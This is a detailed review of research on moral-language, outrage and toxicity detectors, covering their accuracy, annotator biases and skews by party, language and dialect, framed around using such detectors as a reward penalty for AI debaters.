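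The ten categories are probably not independent pieces of evidence. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, applied the same method to party manifestos and found that scores for different foundations mostly correlated at between 0.6 and 0.9, so the method barely distinguished the foundations. If the same is true of tweets, the Democratic lead on purity may largely reflect more moral-sounding language in general. That would weaken the result as an argument against moral foundations theory, but it would matter less for a penalty on all moral language.

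Such a gap would make a penalty fall more often on Democrats. If a threshold flagged 10% of Republican text, and both parties' scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would flag about 14% of Democratic text with a Democratic average 0.19 standard deviations higher, and about 19% with one 0.39 higher. The gap for single tweets would probably be smaller, because Wang and Inbar averaged each account's tweets by day, and single tweets vary more than daily averages do.

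Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress throughout those two years, so we can't tell from the tweets whether a pattern is typical of Democrats or of any party out of power. To separate the two, Wang and Inbar analyzed 2,630,688 speeches from the floor of the House and Senate between 1981 and 2017. They began in 1981 because Democrats had controlled both chambers almost without interruption for the previous half century. Over the whole period, Democrats used reliably more of only two kinds of moral language, care virtue (by 0.15 standard deviations) and fairness virtue (by 0.17). The parties did not differ reliably in the other eight categories.

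Being in the minority had a more consistent effect, as the table shows.

| Category | More common in the Senate from | More common in the House from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority virtue | Majority | Majority |
| Fairness virtue | No reliable difference | Majority |
| Authority vice | No reliable difference | Minority |
| Purity vice | Minority | No reliable difference |
| The other six | Minority | Minority |

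Wang and Inbar found no evidence that power affected Democrats and Republicans differently. The exception for authority virtue makes sense, since the majority in a chamber has more reason than the minority to use words about respect and obedience.

Control of the presidency made little difference to moral language in the speeches. Wang and Inbar found effects in only four categories, all below 0.1 standard deviations. That is hard to reconcile with the tweets, where Democratic moral language rose sharply after a presidential election although control of Congress hadn't changed. Wang and Inbar suggest that Trump may have been a special case, or that Twitter may differ from the floor of Congress. Either way, a designer who tested a detector only on congressional tweets from 2017 could mistake a temporary difference for a permanent one.

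### The same values, applied to different issues

*Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) covers 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress from 2019 to 2023. It found that the parties did not differ meaningfully in the kinds of moral language they used, but that they used it about different issues. Republicans used the language of harm and care to criticize Democratic economic policies, and Democrats used it to criticize Trump's immigration policies. Each party held the presidency for part of this period, so some effects of holding power may have canceled out.

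*Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* (2023) compares the sentences around moral terms and concludes that liberal and conservative politicians mean different things by the same terms. In the park debate, both sides could promise "justice", one for people with nowhere to sleep and the other for residents who obey the law. A word list would flag both promises equally, but a classifier that uses context might not, especially if its annotators found one idea of justice more moral than the other.

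*Pandemic Culture Wars* (Rao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared the moral language of liberals and conservatives in 270 million tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, posted by 2.1 million people in the United States. It estimated each person's ideology from the news sources they shared and the text of their tweets. On lockdowns, masks, schools and vaccines, conservatives more often expressed harm and subversion, while liberals more often expressed care. On the origins of the virus, liberals expressed more harm, perhaps because they feared that speculation would encourage attacks on Asian Americans.

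A detector that mainly picks up accusations would thus have penalized conservatives more on most of these issues, and one that mainly picks up appeals to look after each other would have penalized liberals more, even though both would be measuring the care foundation, which includes harm as its opposite. Many conservatives opposed the restrictions and many liberals supported them, and people who oppose a policy have more reason to talk about the harm it does. Either result therefore need not reflect a lasting difference in temperament.

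Rao and colleagues also compared about 4,000 prominent politicians, journalists and commentators with ordinary users. On lockdowns, masks and schools, the prominent accounts used more moral language in most categories. Vaccines were a partial exception, because ordinary conservatives used more language about harm than prominent conservatives. So detector results from politicians' posts may overstate how often other people moralize, or understate it on some issues.

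### Toxic posts in the 2024 election

Toxicity has to be counted separately from moral language, because either can occur without the other. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 726,566 original posts on X from the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*. One language model assigned posts to campaign issues, and another used the text to classify each post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. They counted a post as toxic if OpenAI's moderation model flagged it for harassment, hate, violence or any of three rarer harms, so their definition is broader than rudeness.

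The model flagged 15.2% of all posts. It flagged 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones. The gap between left and right was modest overall but much larger on particular issues.

| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% |
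| Racial and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Climate change | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Democracy | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| Healthcare and welfare | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% |

Whether a post is flagged often depends more on its topic than on its political leaning. A left-leaning post about violent crime was about four times as likely to be flagged as a right-leaning post about climate change. But detectors may have flagged some of the crime posts for describing violence rather than for hostility, a distinction that Cao and colleagues warn current detectors handle poorly. If a debater's case depends on describing what happened to a victim, the debater could lose reward for presenting that evidence.

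These percentages are flag rates, so they can't establish how toxic either side was. Moderators may have removed some of the worst posts before the researchers collected them. The posts are also a sample from X during one election, when right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by almost three to one.

The posts the model flagged as toxic were much alike in emotion and moral content on the left and the right. A separate emotion classifier labeled 42.4% of the left's toxic posts about democracy as angry, and 41.9% of the right's. The gap was wider on foreign policy, at 28.9% for the left and 40.4% for the right. Care was the most common moral foundation in toxic immigration posts on both sides (32.7% on the left and 34.2% on the right), and harm was the most common in toxic posts about violent crime. On some issues, an outrage penalty might therefore fall more evenly on the two sides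 than a toxicity penalty would, although outrage involves more than anger.

### Party manifestos from 29 countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Stecker and Hopp, however, studied 810 manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. They scored English versions of the manifestos with six tools for detecting moral foundations, including three word lists, word vectors and a trained classifier. Scores from different tools barely correlated, except for those from the original dictionary and a direct extension of it.

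They then tested whether a party's moral language depends on its position on a cultural scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Only 92 manifestos had the necessary expert ratings. Several tools showed a relationship for fairness and loyalty, but its direction differed between tools. The word-vector method mostly showed no relationship.

When Stecker and Hopp applied translated versions of the original dictionary to party manifestos, care language was associated with one end of the cultural scale in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and with the other end in English-speaking ones. These results can't show whether the parties really differ or the translated dictionaries work differently.

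So it is too early to say which side of politics moralizes more in Europe or Latin America. The manifestos are even less useful for studying the large differences in purity that surveys found between countries such as Egypt and Ireland, because none was written in Arabic. Parties also write manifestos by committee as formal documents, and the language may be quite different from how their voters argue.

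### The base rates a penalty would meet

Moral language is common in political and religious argument. In the sermons, about 2% of words matched the dictionary. If sentences averaged 20 words and matches fell at random, roughly a third of sentences would contain at least one. Matches cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but a per-sentence penalty would still apply often. False positives would therefore matter less than they do for a rare property, and much of any skew could come from correct flags. Toxicity is rarer on some issues, such as the economy, where errors on harmless text could account for more of the skew.

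Debate would also change the mix of issues. On social media, each side can choose what to moralize about and avoid the other's favorite subjects, but in a debate both have to address the same question. This could widen the gap in flag rates. In the election data, weighting the nine issues in the table equally gives a flag rate of 21.0% for the left and 29.2% for the right, a gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 across all posts. A designer who picked mostly questions about immigration and abortion would get an even larger gap, while one who picked questions about the economy would get almost none.

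It is less clear how the effect of political power would carry over, since an AI debater is neither in government nor in opposition. It might pick up the effect by imitating what each party wrote during the years covered by its training data. It might also be in a position like the opposition's whenever it has to attack a policy already in force. If a city fines people for sleeping in the park, for example, the debater against the fine can denounce a harm and blame someone for it. If the city has just repealed the fine, the debater who wants it back can do the same, and may then be the one who gets the extra flags.

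## Accuracy tests of moral-language and outrage detectors

Accuracy tests measure a detector's mistakes by comparing its output with labels people gave to the same texts. When a detector is used to penalize debaters, it matters most whether its mistakes differ between kinds of moral language. A detector that flags "the fine is cruel" but misses "the camp dishonors the war dead" would penalize only the debater who wrote the first phrase.

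### How word lists fail

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three moral word lists in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, which grew out of the list that Graham, Haidt and Nosek used on sermons, has nearly 600 words. Version 2.0 has more than 2,000, because its makers started from an expert list and added words with similar meanings. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary has about 3,200.

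The lists overlap little. The first two share 281 words, less than half of the older list and 14% of the newer one. About nine in ten words in the extended dictionary appear in neither of the others. Two designers who each penalize words from a moral foundations dictionary could therefore be penalizing mostly different words.

Some of the errors come from words with more than one sense. "Bully" is on the 2.0 list, and a program that only matches words will count it even where it has its old-fashioned meaning of "excellent". Others come from gaps in the list, which includes "deify" but not "deified". A single word can also decide the result for a long text. In one 140-word post, "refuse" alone produced a match for authority.

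The 2.0 list also puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Nguyen and colleagues found that Reddit posts mentioning a father scored higher for authority on that list, and posts mentioning a mother scored higher for care. In a debate about child custody, a debater could be flagged just for saying which parent the child lives with.

The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions. An earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage used the 2.0 list and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trained classifier, only loyalty stood out. This is a reason for some caution about all word counts of sermons and speeches.

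### A dictionary built by a crowd

Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, objected to letting a few experts decide which words are moral. They argued that moral judgment is often quick and intuitive, and that experts using a thesaurus may not choose the words that trigger it in other people. They instead recruited a crowd of annotators, who each read news articles, looked for one assigned moral foundation in each article, and highlighted any passage that seemed to reflect it.

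Each word then received a weight for each foundation:

weight = times highlighted for the foundation / times seen by annotators looking for it

If annotators looking for care saw the word "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, the word's weight for care would be 0.8. A word can have a weight for each of several foundations, whereas the older lists mostly assign each word to one.

Because people highlighted passages of at least three words, ordinary words gain moral weight when they appear next to moral ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of matches from the extended dictionary correlated with text length at 0.98, compared with 0.59 for the original dictionary. Penalizing the raw number of matches would therefore penalize almost nothing but length. Dividing the number of matches by text length removes this problem.

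Hopp and colleagues recruited annotators to match the US population in party affiliation and gender. The resulting sample leaned slightly left, but they tested whether this affected the annotations and found no significant difference. They also scored news articles with the finished dictionary. Breitbart, on the far right, scored higher on loyalty and authority, and The Huffington Post, on the left, scored higher on care and fairness. They took this as further evidence that the dictionary has no political bias.

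That last inference is weak. A dictionary could miss half of all conservative moral language and still put Breitbart ahead on loyalty. The comparison shows that the dictionary responds to differences the theory predicts, but not that its error rates are equal for liberal and conservative language.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the accuracy of all these methods by measuring how often each ranks a random text that contains a moral foundation above a random text that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A word-vector method like the one Wang and Inbar applied to Congress scored only 0.51 to 0.59. Word lists did better, but worse than a simple trained model, which scored 0.76 to 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues' own classifier, Mformer, scored 0.83 to 0.85.

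Wang and Inbar averaged large numbers of tweets, which cancels out much of the random error, so their results may hold even though the method scores poorly on single texts. But that poor score makes the method a bad choice for deciding which sentences in a debate should reduce a debater's reward.

### Classifiers trained on tweets and Reddit comments

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and training it further on labeled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Many classifiers of this kind are trained on the same two collections of labeled examples.

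The older one, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2016 presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Twenty-three trained annotators labeled them, with at least three annotators per tweet.

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did the same for 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums about US politics, French politics and everyday life. They replaced fairness with equality and proportionality, following the newer version of the theory. They also added a label for "thin morality", a moral judgment with no clear foundation, as when someone just calls an act wrong. Moral comments were too rare for random sampling, so they drew half of the sample from comments in the top 5% for similarity to moral seed words.

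Five annotators labeled almost all of the Reddit corpus. All were undergraduate research assistants at a private university. Trager and colleagues report that the annotators leaned liberal in their politics and moral values and came from families richer than the average American family. They also acknowledge that an annotator's ideology could substantially influence what counts as an expression of justice or respect. A classifier trained on these labels learns what a few liberal-leaning students considered moral language, although two months of training in the theory may have brought the students' judgments closer to its definitions.

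These tests usually measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of moral passages the detector catches). A perfect score is 1. Trager and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.62 on care, 0.58 on equality, 0.51 on purity, 0.45 on loyalty, 0.40 on authority and 0.37 on proportionality.

The F1 gap between equality and proportionality is politically relevant because people on the left tend to endorse equality more, and people on the right proportionality. But the corpus has fewer comments about proportionality, and F1 tends to fall when a category is rare, so rarity may explain part of the gap. A low F1 can also come from either missing too many comments or flagging too many, and those errors would have opposite effects on a debater's reward.

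Classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. The same type of classifier scored 0.51 on authority in comments about US politics but 0.20 in comments about French politics, although both sets were in English. When Trager and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit and tested it on Twitter, it caught 48% of the tweets about care and 18% of those about purity. A classifier trained and tested on Twitter caught 74% of the care tweets and 48% of the purity tweets.

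An AI debater's speeches would be another new kind of text. In the closest thing to a test on such speeches, Nguyen and colleagues ran Mformer, without further training, on 320 arguments from two online debate platforms. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 on the ranking measure, about as well as on its own test data, which is encouraging. It did worse on authority and sanctity than on the other moral foundations. For example, one argument said that spanking doesn't teach some children and that parents should take away something valuable instead. Mformer scored it as care, but the annotators had labelled it authority.

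### Two tests of Claude Sonnet 4

A prompted language model needs no such training. Two studies from 2025 tested this approach with the same model, largely the same tweets and the same researchers, and came to opposite conclusions.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. They counted a tweet as expressing a moral foundation if any annotator said it did, which is common practice. Measured this way, the language models missed most of the loyalty, authority and sanctity language, and Skórski and Landowska concluded that prompting can't replace fine-tuning.

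Later that year, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a statistical model in *Beyond Human Judgment* to estimate how reliable each annotator was and, from that, how likely each tweet was to express each foundation. They no longer treated any annotator's label as the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 now missed few cases and ranked among the better annotators on most foundations.

The table gives the percentage of tweets with each foundation that a detector missed and the percentage of tweets without it that the detector flagged.

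| Foundation | Sonnet 4 missed (any annotator) | Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged (any annotator) | DeBERTa missed (any annotator) | DeBERTa wrongly flagged (any annotator) | Sonnet 4 missed (estimated truth) | Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged (estimated truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25.4 | 33.9 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 35.8 |
| Fairness | 32.2 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Loyalty | 67.6 | 8.3 | 26.7 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
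| Authority | 58.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Sanctity | 64.6 | 9.5 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 7.8 | 12.2 |

(DeBERTa's figures for authority and sanctity may be a little flattering. Its published recall on those two foundations implies that it missed 26% and 35%, so the researchers probably used different thresholds for different columns.)

*The Moral Gap* suggests that a penalty based on Sonnet 4 would catch most appeals to care and fairness but miss most appeals to the binding foundations, while *Beyond Human Judgment* suggests it would catch nearly all of both. Both studies found that Sonnet 4 wrongly detected care language in about a third of the tweets that had none, far more often than it wrongly detected sanctity language.

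The prompt also matters, though it probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In *The Moral Gap*, a fuller prompt only reduced the share of loyalty language that Sonnet 4 missed from 68% to 61%. For sanctity, the share fell from 65% to 42%, but wrong flags rose from 9.5% to 22%. The prompt had the largest effect on the simplest question, whether a tweet contains any moral language. With the fuller prompt, Sonnet 4 missed 5.5% of moral tweets instead of 15%, but it wrongly flagged 60% of nonmoral ones instead of 33%. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 7.5%. Rewriting the prompt to make the detector more thorough could therefore nearly double how often a debater loses reward for a passage without moral language.

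### Why the labeling rule changes the result

Annotators often disagree about these tweets. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that individual annotators applied a loyalty label 13.6% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues counted a tweet as containing loyalty if at least one annotator had marked it, and so found loyalty in 31.1% of tweets. This rule inflates the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) most, because annotators agree less about them. It multiplies their rates by 2.3 or 2.4, and the rates for care and fairness by 1.9 or 2.0.

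The statistical model in *Beyond Human Judgment* gives less weight to annotators whose judgments others rarely share. It assumes that each tweet either expresses a given moral foundation or doesn't, and that each annotator has their own rates of missing the foundation when it is present and seeing it when it is absent. The researchers then look for the combination of tweet labels and error rates that best explains the annotators' judgments.

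Take a tweet that three people read and only one marks for loyalty. The average human annotator in the study missed 46.9% of loyalty language and wrongly marked 8.6% of the other tweets. With those errors, a marking rate of 13.6% implies that about 11% of tweets really express loyalty, which is odds of 0.126 to 1. The odds for this tweet are then

0.126 × (0.531 / 0.086) × (0.469 / 0.914)² ≈ 0.20

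or a probability of about 17%. The any-annotator rule counts the tweet as a definite case of loyalty, so a detector that leaves it alone has made a mistake. The statistical model considers it probably a false alarm by one annotator, and a detector that leaves it alone is probably right.

The same assumptions can explain the whole gap for loyalty. If three average annotators read every tweet, at least one would mistakenly mark loyalty in about 24% of the tweets that have none. These tweets would outnumber the real cases two to one, so even a perfect detector would seem to miss 68% of loyalty under the any-annotator rule. Sonnet 4's measured miss rate was 67.6%. The calculation is too rough to expect so close a match, since annotators differ and many tweets had more than three of them, but it shows how much of an apparent failure the rule alone can produce.

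However, the stray marks can't all be random errors. If they were, a classifier that caught 73% of the loyalty tweets would also flag about 60% of the others. DeBERTa caught 73% and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, so it must have learned some regularity in what the lone annotators marked.

That regularity might reflect each annotator's habits. Ren and colleagues added a layer to a classifier to learn these habits, and its average F1 score for predicting individual labels rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for purity and from 0.57 to 0.71 for authority, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 for fairness. Some annotators consistently see purity or authority where others don't. They may be applying a broader definition rather than making mistakes, but the statistical model in *Beyond Human Judgment* can't distinguish between the two. If most annotators share a narrow idea of loyalty, the model will treat labels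 based on that idea as correct.

*Beyond Human Judgment* also added each language model to the pool as one more annotator, so the model's labels partly determined the truth it was tested against. For the example tweet with one mark out of three, a "yes" from Sonnet 4 would raise the probability of loyalty from 17% to about 47%, and a "no" would lower it to about 5%.

The researchers gave an independent expert a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the models in most cases. One of the published examples is a Reddit comment that urges someone to call the police about a stolen cat. No annotator had marked it as moral, but Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the comment appeals to the police to restore order. That is a defensible reading of the theory, but a penalty based on it would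 punish a debater for suggesting that a victim report a crime.

Miss rates were also uneven in other kinds of text. On sentences from news articles, *Beyond Human Judgment* found that Sonnet 4 missed 9% of care and 19% of fairness, but 34% of authority, 36% of sanctity and 45% of loyalty. The estimated truth is less reliable for these sentences, because crowd workers labeled them and the average worker missed more than half of every foundation. Other models had different weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, missed only 17% of loyalty in the news sentences but 48% of sanctity. On Reddit comments, Sonnet 4 missed only 9% of loyalty and 8% of sanctity. So the skew depends on the model and the kind of text, even when the method of estimating the truth stays the same.

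The choice between the rules depends partly on the penalty's purpose. A designer has a reason to count every annotator's label if they worry that some judges will be swayed by an appeal that others don't notice. They should give a lone label less weight if they want to penalize only what people generally recognize as moralizing. Counting every label would bring in more binding language in particular, which would shift some of the penalty toward debaters who rely on it.

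### Models released since

Language models have improved quickly since mid-2025, and error rates for each moral foundation are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. *Less Is Moral* (2026), a comparison from September, still uses older or smaller models for its prompted detectors. It found that prompted models remain competitive with fine-tuned ones on short texts, but fine-tuning seemed more useful when moral cues are spread through a longer text, which is more likely in a debate speech than in a tweet.

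A stronger model might read tone and context better and so make fewer plain errors. But a stronger model wouldn't resolve whether a tweet should count as moral when one annotator in three marks it that way. Two equally capable models could also set different cutoffs for what counts as moral, as Sonnet 4 did with two different prompts.

In additional experiments for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data because of abusive or sexual language. A detector that rejects a passage returns no score, so the designer has to decide whether to count the rejection as a flag. Doing so would add an untested toxicity penalty.

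### Detecting outrage

Outrage detectors have a different target, and their makers have worried more about annotators' politics. Brady and colleagues started their Digital Outrage Classifier with 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, which angered both liberals and conservatives. Ten annotators, five liberals and five conservatives, read each tweet. Expert annotators then labeled another 10,000 tweets about four other controversies, including a nonpolitical one.

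The researchers split all 26,000 tweets into fifths, trained the classifier on four of them and tested it on the other, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tweet. The classifier was right 75% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.71. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 56% of the time, because about 44% of the tweets contained outrage.

As another check, the researchers replaced one member of a panel of eight experts with the classifier. The panel's reliability fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87. They took this as a sign that the classifier labels tweets much as an expert does, though replacing one of eight members can't change the panel's reliability much.

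They also tested whether liberals and conservatives recognize outrage differently. If the two camps had very different ideas of it, politically mixed groups of annotators should agree less than uniform groups. Mixed groups of five had a reliability of 0.69, and uniform groups averaged 0.70. Such a small difference is reassuring on a subject as divisive as Kavanaugh, because annotators who saw outrage mainly in their opponents' tweets would have lowered agreement in the mixed groups. But the statistic mostly reflects whether annotators single out the same tweets, so it would not show whether one camp applied the label somewhat more often to everything.

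Brady and colleagues warn that the classifier may do worse outside the kind of text it was trained on, which was moral and political arguments on Twitter. They also point out that it was trained on consensus judgments, while particular networks may express outrage in their own ways. For instance, it might miss outrage in a community that uses irony or religious language but flag it in a community with a more familiar style.

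Annotators also see only the text, so their labels may misjudge how outraged the writer was. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023), researchers contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they were. Other people who read the tweets consistently judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers had reported. The effect was stronger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media, and these might well be the people who would volunteer to label political tweets.

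The tweets' authors might also have exaggerated their outrage, in which case the readers would have read the text correctly. Brady said in remarks carried by Nordot that early data suggest exaggeration can't fully explain the effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate authors' motives from readers' bias.

We can't ask an AI debater how angry it was, and the judge will react to the text either way. So readers' impression of outrage may be the better target for a penalty. Overperception would cause a political skew only if readers exaggerate one side's outrage more than the other's, for example because they assume their opponents are always furious. Balanced panels of annotators give some protection against that. A prompted language model has no such panel, and it may have learned what counts as outrage from the same heavy users of political social media.

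### Languages other than English

The Twitter and Reddit corpora and the news collection behind the extended dictionary are all in English. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Native speakers labeled each tweet for hate speech and up to three moral categories, and highlighted the words that justified each category. The researchers gave the same task to two language models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

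The models were fairly good at recognizing hate speech, with F1 scores from 0.61 to 0.84, but poor at identifying moral categories. The table shows their scores on the moral categories when they received instructions but no examples.

| Language | LLaMA 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Persian | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Portuguese | 0.26 | 0.27 |

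These scores are low even though the researchers gave credit for matching any one of a tweet's labels. They are low partly because the models had to distinguish each foundation's virtue from its vice (care from harm, loyalty from betrayal), which is harder than only naming the foundation.

Trager and colleagues stress that the models did worse in Persian and Portuguese. But both models did best in Italian, and LLaMA did about as well in Persian as in English. Every language except Portuguese had only one annotator, so a model's score partly measures how closely it agrees with that person. The tweets also came from different hate-speech collections. The Portuguese ones were about the resignation of a justice minister in Brazil, and many of the Italian ones were about immigration or politicians. Differences in topic and annotator could account for most of the gaps in the table.

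The hate speech rarely lacked moral language. In all four languages it mostly accused its targets of moral violations, but Italian and English tweets more often invoked degradation, while Portuguese and Persian tweets more often invoked unfairness. If this pattern holds beyond these collections, a detector that is weak on one moral foundation would miss more hostile moralizing in some languages than in others.

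Comparable accuracy tests for Chinese, Japanese and Arabic are hard to find. The gap is serious for Arabic because Egyptians rated purity highly in surveys, and purity is one of the moral foundations on which annotators agree least, even in English.

A designer could translate everything into English before scoring it. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) argues, using the existing labeled corpora, that moral meaning survives translation. But translation does not by itself make the detectors reliable. Stecker and Hopp scored English versions of party manifestos, and most of their tools still disagreed with one another.

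### Error rates by the author's politics

None of these tests reports false positive and false negative rates separately for liberal and conservative authors, which is the comparison a designer most needs, although a more specialized study may have done so. The tests break errors down by foundation, language or topic. To estimate political skew from the errors for each foundation, a designer would have to assume how much each side uses each foundation, and counts from real speeches and posts are inconsistent on this.

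Some of the data for a direct test already exist. The Digital Outrage Classifier's training set includes 2,500 tweets from conservatives about one controversy and 2,500 from liberals about another, but the classifier's published accuracy is for all topics combined. Trager and colleagues report separate scores for comments on US politics, but they group the forum r/Conservative with r/politics and the left-wing r/antiwork. Their corpus contains nearly 1,800 comments each from r/Conservative and r/antiwork, so anyone with the data could compare a detector's errors on the two forums.

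The result could still mislead, because a detector that shared the blind spots of the corpus's liberal-leaning annotators would appear accurate on both forums. A fair test would also need labels from conservatives, and would have to report the detector's errors against each group's labels separately.

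## Audits of toxicity classifiers on dialect, identity terms and other languages

Auditors have been comparing toxicity classifiers' errors on text from different groups for almost a decade. They usually compare dialects, minorities or languages, and seldom political parties. The audits are still relevant to a toxicity penalty for debaters, because a debater can write like one group, or name a group, without being rude to anyone.

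### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Perspective API, launched in 2017 by Google's Jigsaw unit, is an online service that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017, including 0.20 for "I am a man" and 0.42 for "I am a woman". Jigsaw researchers found that early classifiers also gave unreasonably high scores to "I am a gay man".

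Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate also held for the training data, then

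share of comments with "gay" that are toxic = (3% × 9.6%) / 0.5% ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" and about 10% for "feminist", which is no higher than average. A model that treats "gay" as evidence of toxicity will be right about most of the comments that contain the word. It had few training examples of people using the word to describe themselves. Length probably made the problem worse, since toxic comments tended to be short, and so is "I am a gay man".

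Dixon and colleagues tested for the bias with templates. They wrote sentences with a gap, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (not toxic) and "I hate all ___" (toxic), and filled the gap with 51 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The method works like a swap test, because only the identity term changes within a template. The researchers then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

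unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPR of term t|

To fix the imbalance, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples down to the average, separately for short and long comments. They didn't need to label the additions, because encyclopedia articles are almost never toxic (in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic). As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 random passages instead, and they trained each version ten times.

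The unevenness fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages but rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. A single model's total can't exceed 51, the number of terms, so these figures presumably combine the ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10 with the targeted passages. The model still ranked ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones just as well as before.

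So the extra data removed a little under a third of the unevenness, and it could help only with terms on the list. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments Jigsaw released for a public competition. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would flag only the second.

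The two sides of a debate may not need the same identity terms. If the question is whether adoption agencies may turn away gay couples, the debater who opposes such refusals can hardly avoid the word "gay", while the other can argue largely about conscience and religious freedom. A detector with the bias that Dixon and colleagues described would then lower the first debater's reward because they named the people affected.

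### Tweets in African American English

A classifier can also react to dialect when a text names no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of phrases that mean the same thing in African American English (AAE) and in other American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers don't understand as an insult, scored 95%.

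A larger test used two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. The first has about 25,000 tweets labeled hate speech, offensive or neither, which its makers found by starting from a database of hate-speech terms. The second has about 100,000 tweets labeled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Neither collection records the dialect of a tweet, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model combined the locations with US census data on race and ethnicity to learn which words were typical of which populations. It gives each tweet a probability of being in AAE and another of being in what the researchers call white-aligned English. The higher a tweet's probability of being in AAE, the more likely workers were to have labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in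 the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second).

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: non-offensive tweets wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: non-abusive tweets wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| First collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
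| Second collection: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on AAE overall even though it wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets five times as often. This was possible because so few of the AAE tweets in that collection were harmless. The classifier got only 5.7% of AAE tweets wrong in total, so harmless tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE tweets. A designer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the detector favored AAE.

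The rate of the opposite error also differed by dialect. Among tweets in the second collection that workers had labeled hateful, abusive or spam, the classifier marked 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as ordinary, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones. Under a penalty based on this classifier, both errors would disadvantage a debater with an AAE style.

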